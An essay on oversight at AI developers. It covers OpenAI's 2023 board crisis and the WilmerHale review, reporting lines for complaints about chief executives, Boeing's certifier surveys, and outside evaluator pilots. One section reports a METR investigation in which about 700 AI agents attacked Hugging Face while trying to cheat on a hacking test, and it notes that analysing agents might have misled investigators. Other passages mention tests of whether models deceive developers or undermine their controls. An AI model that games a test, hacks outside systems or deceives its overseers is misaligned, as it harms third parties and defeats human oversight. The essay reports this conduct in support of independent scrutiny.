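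### What OpenAI's directors heard in 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's directors privately heard concerns about their chief executive. They dismissed him, and within days nearly all the staff had called on the directors to resign.

Much of what the public knows about this comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Several former directors and executives testified under oath. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The claims were for breach of a charitable trust and unjust enrichment, so the verdict didn't settle whether Sam Altman had been honest with his board. Two of the main witnesses against him, Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, now run their own AI companies.

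In autumn 2023 OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Sutskever worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner came from outside it. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He didn't propose it while most directors seemed friendly with Altman, but after several of them left, he confided in Toner. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Toner called this a starting point for the decision. She described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause.

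The three outside directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

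One allegation directly concerned safety. According to Futurism, Murati testified that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal board. Sutskever's memo contained a similar claim about GPT-4 Turbo. But he had not checked it with the lawyer involved, and he admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review.

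The directors had other sources too. The Daily Beast's *Senior OpenAI Leaders Claimed Sam Altman Was ‘Psychologically Abusive’ Before Ouster* cites a Washington Post report that senior leaders had taken complaints about Altman to the board. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra.

The person who took the warning past the chief executive was a co-founder with a seat on the board, and even he waited about a year. An evaluator three levels down would have had no obvious way to do the same.

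The evidence in Sutskever's 52-page memo was also narrow, because he took much of it from Murati without checking it. The memo named people who could confirm or deny particular episodes, but he didn't speak to them and didn't know whether the other directors had. He later said that second-hand knowledge should prompt further investigation, and that the board rushed the process because it was inexperienced. A law firm already working for the outside directors could have interviewed the people named in the memo and told the board which allegations the evidence supported.

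### The removal and the staff letter

On 17 November 2023 the four other directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them, and removed Brockman from the board. Senior executives told them OpenAI would collapse unless Altman came back. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and calling the dismissal "an evil coup". Sutskever said the directors also briefly discussed merging with Anthropic, which he opposed.

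About 95 per cent of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate Altman. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. He testified that he signed to try to save the company from destruction. Transformer noted that four people known for their concern about safety, among them Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, appeared not to have signed, although Leike did call for the board to resign.

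On 21 November the board agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined: Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. In court, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning. According to California Insider, these included replacing the old board and vetting a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. If so, Altman had a say in who would next examine the complaints about him.

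Altman rejects the accusations. He testified that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he said there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but no attempt to deceive the board. According to The Mendocino Voice, when Musk's lawyer listed four witnesses who had accused Altman of lying or misleading them, Altman replied that he wasn't aware of what they had said but didn't agree. He said he had returned to OpenAI because he cared about its mission and its people.

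OpenAI dismissed the lawsuit as sour grapes from a competitor. It also called its chief futurist, Joshua Achiam, as a witness. He testified that the company was deeply committed to safety and praised Altman's leadership. Local News Matters reports that he acknowledged having held more than $10 million of equity in the company.

### What the WilmerHale review decided

In December 2023 OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events. Taylor and Summers interviewed several firms before choosing it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). Neither man had been on the board that dismissed Altman, and Sutskever later said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but they had joined the board as part of the settlement that brought Altman back.

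WilmerHale conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. It also found that the directors had dismissed Altman because they had lost trust in him, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, finances or statements to investors. They had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. The firm concluded that they had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared its full confidence in Altman and gave him back his board seat.

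That conclusion is limited, because a chief executive can mislead his directors in ways that don't force them to dismiss him but would matter a great deal to anyone relying on his word about a launch. The summary also contains no finding on whether any particular allegation was true.

The finding about safety describes the directors' motives and doesn't settle whether Altman misreported the lawyers' view of a safety review, as Murati later testified he did. If he did, the directors could reasonably have treated the episode as a question of trust, but it would also have been a safety failing. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board can't accept a chief executive skipping a safety review and misleading colleagues about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer and asked him to assume their version of the facts was true. John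 Coates, a Harvard law professor and an expert for OpenAI, said Schizer's testimony was repeatedly wrong, particularly about whether OpenAI's transactions had been fair to the nonprofit.

According to Transformer, The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information. OpenAI said that many employees had cooperated. These may both be true, because some employees could have cooperated under their own names while others with worse news stayed away. The new board created an anonymous hotline, but announced it with the results of the review, too late for anyone to use it to contribute to the review.

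Any company that investigates its chief executive should give staff a confidential way to contact the investigators from the first day. The outside law firm should run this channel and tell staff who will see their names. The published summary should include the number of people who used it.

### The complaints and the letter

Senior people complained about Altman in private, and their complaints reached the directors. Then almost the whole company publicly backed him. A board could take the complaints as proof that it should trust private warnings, or the public support as proof that a few unhappy executives had misled it.

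The letter is weak evidence about Altman's honesty. It listed its signers, so colleagues could see who hadn't signed. Staff were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Microsoft had offered jobs to those who left. Many probably admired Altman too, but they had to choose between his return and what looked like the end of the company, and the board had given them little evidence against him. Sutskever signed although he had written the memo, which shows that someone could sign and still seriously distrust Altman.

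An anonymous staff survey in October 2023 would probably have missed the problem. OpenAI had about 770 employees, most of whom had few direct dealings with Altman. Suppose ten people worked closely with him and four of them said he had told them something false in the past six months. That would be 40 per cent of the people who could know, but about half of one per cent of the staff. The company couldn't have published the result for the ten without exposing them, and garbling their answers to protect them would have made the figure useless. The directors, or a lawyer acting for them, would have had to interview those ten people.

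During the crisis, a secret ballot could have separated two questions that the letter combined. Someone in Sutskever's position might have answered no to "Do you trust what Altman tells you?" and yes to "Should he come back?" Altman might still have won easily on both.

The lessons conflict less if the board treats neither the complaints nor the letter as conclusive. Four people who describe the same deception may be right even if 700 others never saw it. They may also be repeating what one of them told the rest, so the board has to check. Staff support matters for a different reason, because a company can't easily carry out a dismissal that its employees reject. The old board gave staff no findings from an independent investigator, and it probably couldn't publish the memo without exposing its sources. A short summary from an outside law firm might not have persuaded everyone, but it would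 have given them more to consider than a few sentences about candour.

### Who could act on a report about the chief executive

A quick way to test a company's arrangements is to ask who would first read a safety report about its chief executive, and who could act on it.

| Company | Who reads it first | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Compliance | The board, or the nonprofit that appoints the board |
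| Anthropic | A recipient the employee chooses from a list | The board, some of whose members the LTBT elects |
| Google DeepMind | The company would have to show this | Alphabet's chief executive or its board |
| Meta | The company would have to show this | The board, but the chief executive controls most shareholder votes |
| xAI | The company would have to show this | SpaceX's board, but Musk reportedly controls most shareholder votes |

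### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the SSC in May 2024. Its first members included Altman, Taylor, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*). Altman would therefore have received any report about himself that went to the committee.

In September 2024 OpenAI removed him and made the SSC a committee of independent directors. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, served alongside D'Angelo and Seligman. OpenAI said the committee would receive briefings on the safety of major models and could, with the full board, delay a release.

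The committee's position became clearer when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Under terms agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and can require safeguards or halt a release. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board. He is not on the company's board but can observe its meetings. At the time, nearly all the other directors, including Altman, sat on both boards, though the membership may have changed since.

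Unlike the SAG, the SSC can halt a release, but only if someone tells its directors there is a reason to. They hear about models mainly from company leaders, and Compliance decides which safety reports to pass on to them.

OpenAI made several decisions in 2026 that should have involved the committee: it released Astra, paused some of its training in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Executives explained the last two in public, but their statements don't establish what the directors did. An assessor should ask for the committee's minutes on all three decisions, and check whether it received the SAG's advice before or after each one and whether it has ever delayed a release that management wanted. If the committee has never disagreed with management, that may be because the managers were good or because it heard only from them.

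### Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has a second body above its managers, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects some of the company's directors. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it planned for the trust to eventually elect a majority of them. The trustees hold no Anthropic shares. Anthropic chose the first trustees, and sitting trustees choose their successors for one-year terms in consultation with the company.

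Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. The company plans to list its shares, so an assessor should check the listing documents for the exact threshold and who holds enough votes to reach it. If the founders and a few large investors could reach that threshold together, the trustees would have to consider that before removing a director whom those shareholders support.

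Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must regularly brief the trustees on training plans, test results and safeguards. It must also give at least 200 employees the final, unredacted Risk Reports. If the report sent to the board left out a serious problem, one of those employees might notice. The trustees can also order an outside review of a Risk Report, which gives them an assessment that the chief executive didn't write.

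The policy doesn't guarantee that a report about the chief executive will go straight to a director, and it doesn't require anyone to send the LTBT's trustees the board's quarterly updates on reported breaches. The trustees, who elect directors, might therefore never learn that staff had complained about the chief executive unless a director told them. Anthropic could close both gaps by adding two sentences to the policy, one requiring that such reports go to an independent director and the other requiring that the trustees receive the updates.

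### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

None of these three developers had published its reporting rules by January 2026, so a director or assessor would have to ask who receives a report about the chief executive. The companies' ownership is public enough to show who could act on such a report.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet and could act on a report about Hassabis. A report about Pichai would have to go to Alphabet's directors. The company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of the shareholder votes, so they could replace those directors.

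At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls most of the shareholder votes. The directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then elect new ones. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which Musk runs. *Disappearing Emails*, by the blogger ppb1701, relays a Reuters report that SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing showed him with 83.8 per cent of the votes and 42.5 per cent of the equity. If that is right, SpaceX's directors are in much the same position as Meta's.

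US stock-market rules help a little. They require a listed company's audit committee to consist of independent directors and to have a procedure for employees to complain anonymously about accounting. An engineer at Alphabet or Meta who suspects the chief executive of falsifying the accounts therefore has a legally required way to tell independent directors. No equivalent rule covers an engineer who thinks the chief executive has misled the board about a dangerous model, though a company could extend the procedure to safety by changing the committee's charter.

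Independent directors at a founder-controlled company can still question the founder, put their objections on record and resign publicly. Those steps may embarrass the founder into changing a decision, but they can't force a change. A covered employee at such a company who reasonably believes that the founder is concealing a catastrophic danger has a stronger reason to go to California's Attorney General, because nobody inside the company can overrule the founder.

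## Bringing in outside reviewers

Directors who hear about safety mainly from executives can ask outside reviewers to check what the executives say and publish the findings. But the company usually chooses the reviewers, what they read and whom they meet, so it can limit what they find.

### A model can pass when the company would fail

An outside assessor might repeat a company's hacking test on a new model and correctly agree that the model is safe to release. But the same company may have given a poor performance review to the evaluator who insisted on running the full test, and the next evaluator may then keep quiet when her manager cuts a test short. Someone has to review how the company is run to discover that evaluators are being discouraged from speaking up.

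Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model. Its examples include whether the company monitors every use of a model and how it responds to worrying behaviour. Outsiders have often tested only the final version shortly before release, which is too late to catch dangers that arise during training or internal use.

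The nonprofit METR assessed companies rather than single models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose. METR designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company is about to release a model. But monitoring is only part of how a company is run, so an assessor who wants to know whether managers suppress warnings must also interview staff and read old drafts.

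### What to agree before the review starts

| Term | A workable arrangement | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Independent directors choose the assessor, and only they can end the review early | An executive picking a friendly firm |
| Payment | A fixed fee from the board's budget, or outside funding, with no shares in the company | A fee that depends on the next contract |
| Scope | Written questions, including at least one about management, which the assessor can extend | A narrow review that the company later presents as a general approval |
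| Documents | The assessor chooses from a full index and can see drafts, dissents and closed reports | A selection that leaves out the worst cases |
| Staff | The assessor picks names from a complete staff list and meets people alone | Interviews only with people whom managers trust |
| Publication | The company can remove specific kinds of secret but can't change a conclusion | Months of negotiation over an unwelcome sentence |
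| Findings | The full report goes to the directors, who must answer each recommendation by a set date | A good report that nobody acts on |

The company can reasonably refuse some of the assessor's requests, but the assessor should publish a list of what it asked for and what it received with its conclusions. Otherwise, if the assessor reports finding no retaliation, readers can't tell whether there was none or whether the assessor never met anyone who had complained.

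These terms matter most when the review concerns an executive, as WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's dismissal did.

### Boeing's survey of its own certifiers

Boeing is a useful example because the company, and later an outside panel, asked its staff about pressure from managers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets Boeing engineers do some of the checks on its behalf. They have to judge Boeing's designs as the FAA would, although Boeing pays them.

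Boeing surveyed the engineers in November 2016, while it was seeking certification of its 737 MAX. Thirty-nine per cent of those who replied perceived "potential undue pressure", and 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two 737 MAXs crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The public learned of the survey in October 2019, seven months after the second crash. A whistleblower had given it to the U.S. House committee investigating the aircraft, which cited it in its final report in 2020. Boeing changed who these engineers reported to after the crashes. But when the FAA questioned a small group of them in 2021, about a third still described pressure or other obstacles.

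Boeing had reason to act on the 2016 survey even though it doesn't prove that pressure caused the fault in the MAX. The survey also covered engineers who worked on other aircraft, and "potential undue pressure" could mean anything from a tight deadline to a threat. But if more than a quarter of the people who certify a company's aircraft are afraid to report pressure, the company should find out what they fear before it relies on their signatures. An outside assessor with a right to see every staff survey would have found this one within days.

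### What the expert panel found in 2024

In December 2020 Congress ordered an independent review of Boeing's safety culture and of the arrangement that lets its engineers act for the FAA. The FAA chose the experts, who came from airlines, manufacturers, unions, universities and government. One of them, the aerospace engineer Javier de Luis, had lost his sister in the second 737 MAX crash. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys, conducted more than 250 interviews and visited six company sites. It published 27 findings and 53 recommendations in February 2024.

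The panel found problems at Boeing that a count of reports wouldn't have revealed. It described a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety culture. Employees were unsure which of several reporting systems to use and when. Some of the people the panel interviewed, including engineers who acted for the FAA, doubted that the systems would protect them from retaliation.

The panel thought the new reporting line had reduced interference with those engineers, but Boeing managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that determine who is furloughed. AI developers that move safety staff out of research should check for the same weakness.

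No assessor at an AI developer has had as strong a position as the Boeing panel. Boeing could not choose the panel's members or keep its conclusions private, and the panel's report went to the FAA, which regulates the company. Two days after publication, the FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for fixing its quality problems and told it to take account of the panel's findings.

However, the review panel didn't report until more than seven years after the survey. That was also seven weeks after the cover over an unused door blew off a 737 MAX in flight, though the panel wasn't set up to investigate particular accidents. An AI developer should therefore review management on a regular schedule instead of waiting for a disaster.

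### METR's investigation at OpenAI

The best-documented outside investigation at an AI developer followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 700 AI agents had joined in attacking Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test of hacking skill.

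OpenAI first invited the outside reviewers for two days, then twice more after they pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, from a simpler and broader search. They revised their report substantially. If the investigation had ended as planned, it would have relied on a much smaller sample that the company had picked.

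The investigators could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and found them forthcoming.

| Term | What METR agreed |
|---|---|
| Payment | None, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI |
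| Period covered | 26 June to 13 July, which OpenAI chose |
| Questions | Seven, mainly about what the agents did and why |
| Excluded | OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms |

METR stated at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR quoted more than 100 pieces of the agents' reasoning in its private report, but OpenAI limited it to 30 in the public one. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR didn't see OpenAI's own account before publication and didn't check the claims in it.

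The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. The agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes missed for a while. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the agents had misled it.

METR's report is a good account of what the models did. A director can't learn from it whether a manager had ignored warnings about monitoring, because nobody asked the investigators to find out. OpenAI's invitation also didn't cover the cause of the behaviour or whether the company's remedies would work. In July METR had argued that a full investigation should also address both questions, according to The Decoder. It accepted that this could take weeks or months.

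### How METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports

METR has had a longer relationship with Anthropic. In a pilot, METR (2025) read an unpublished critique that Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team had written of the company's report on sabotage risks. It also asked Anthropic to confirm, in a checklist, the assumptions METR's assessment would depend on. METR couldn't publish the answers, so readers had to trust its judgement of them.

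When METR (2026) reviewed the report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, it saw the full text and assessed what Anthropic had removed from the public version, including whether the stated reasons were sound. Other assessors could easily do the same. A reviewer who has read the removed passages can tell whether the company cut them to protect trade secrets or to avoid embarrassment.

These reviews mainly concern Anthropic's case that a model is safe, but they can also expose poor practice at the company. For its review of the section on automated research, METR had a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. In that review, METR criticised Anthropic for following up only the worrying answers in a staff survey. An assessor who tested only the model would have had no reason to look at the survey.

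### The September pledges and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to placing outside assessors inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access". On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord's auditor clause as a pledge to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators.

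The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. OpenAI described its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A signatory could claim to have kept that commitment by hiring a firm to check whether a filter blocks dangerous requests, even if nobody had asked staff whether they could object to a launch.

### What had begun by early December

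Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started giving access to METR, an outside evaluator. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require them to remove narrowly defined information, but they can publicly question that decision.

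METR can't see customer data, the design of the models or legally privileged information. The last exclusion could matter a great deal for a review of management, because the file may be privileged if company lawyers investigate a complaint about an executive. METR might then never see the complaint from which it would learn most about how Anthropic is run. Anthropic could solve this by having an independent director give METR a factual summary of each case.

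Anthropic's other assessors have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the August Risk Report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier for assessors who can publish without approval but have less access than METR.

OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how models behave, is to spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

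Under one valuable term of its agreement, Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee, and Transluce can take disputes there directly. The committee's directors will therefore receive at least one report that managers haven't edited. Transluce will also publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project in which six people will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. According to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. METR plans to examine misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to test the company's monitoring. In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent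 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. That may make the models safer, but Goodfire's findings are a weaker check on OpenAI because they are mainly for the people who built the models.

On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. Apollo had already mentioned limits in its November announcement, so it may have been referring to terms it accepted then rather than to a later change. None of these pilots is a review of how OpenAI treats its safety staff. None had published its final report by early December, so nobody can yet compare the terms with the results.

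### Whether assessors can speak to staff in private

Apollo can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages.

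OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to meet people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A list is partly justified, because an engineer might reveal a secret unrelated to the assessment. But an evaluator whose manager told her to delete a result can't quietly tell Apollo about it unless she is on the list. She has particular reason to be careful after OpenAI dismissed a researcher who says the company objected to how he communicated with METR.

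Even an approved employee has limited protection, because Apollo may need OpenAI to confirm what she says before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This helps readers, but a manager may learn from it that someone raised the subject. Apollo should therefore look for a document that proves the same point before asking OpenAI.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. The day before the announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews. Anthropic's encouragement doesn't guarantee privacy, though, so an employee should ask whether Anthropic can read her messages to METR before she sends one about her manager.

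A company that wants assessors to hear bad news could tell its staff:

> Any of you may talk to the assessors, whether they contact you or you contact them. You don't need permission, and your manager won't be told. The assessors will ask you before they use anything that could identify you. Please don't give them customer data or model files. If you aren't sure whether you can share something, ask them to request it from us without naming you.

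### Laws that could reach management

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks that describe how they use outside assessors and how they make sure staff follow the framework. An assessor can compare those descriptions with what the developer does, but the law doesn't require an outside audit or give assessors a right of access to the company.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice are expected to use independent outside evaluators for their most capable models, with some exceptions. These evaluators mainly review models, but an assessor could also draw some questions about the company from the Code's examples of a healthy risk culture.

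California's auditor registry can help a company find an assessor and help the public check who that assessor is, but being listed doesn't give an assessor access to a company's files. With an audit requirement such as Illinois SB 315, the first thing to check is how the law defines the auditor's task. If the auditor must check whether a developer follows its own published rules, the audit will cover management's conduct wherever those rules include promises about it, such as a ban on retaliation or a duty to send staff objections to the board. A company with vague rules would then pass more easily. A director relying on such an audit should also check whether the auditor could interview staff alone and who received the full report.

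### Goodwill and secrecy

Without a legal right of entry, an assessor depends on the company to invite it back. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, METR acknowledged that it needs good relationships with developers and didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

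For METR, this pressure comes mainly from needing access to unreleased models, which funding can't buy. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need a developer's fee. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though talks with Anthropic had since become easier.

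Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison fits METR's daily access, but unlike a bank, Anthropic can choose its examiner and later decide not to have one.

The companies' fears about secrecy are also reasonable. A competitor or a foreign government could learn a lot from an assessor's notes. Assessors may be easier to attack than developers, and one that kept the design of an unreleased model on its own computers would be a tempting target. METR disclosed that intruders had stolen a key to its account for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

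Most of this risk comes from where the evidence is kept and what becomes public. Assessors can work at the company's offices on its computers, as METR and Transluce do, and leave the evidence there. A review of management also requires fewer dangerous secrets than a review of a model. To find out whether a manager shortened a test, an assessor needs the test plan, the emails and an hour with the evaluator, but not the model's design. Companies therefore have less reason to restrict reviews of management than reviews of models, which they have already begun to allow.

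When the company and the outside assessor disagree over a redaction, the company shouldn't make the final decision alone. They could name a retired judge or a security specialist in advance to read the passage and decide within a week whether it contains a real secret. The assessor could also have a two- or three-year contract that only the independent directors can end, and the directors would have to state their reasons publicly. The assessor would still need the company's cooperation, but an executive annoyed by one bad report couldn't end the review.
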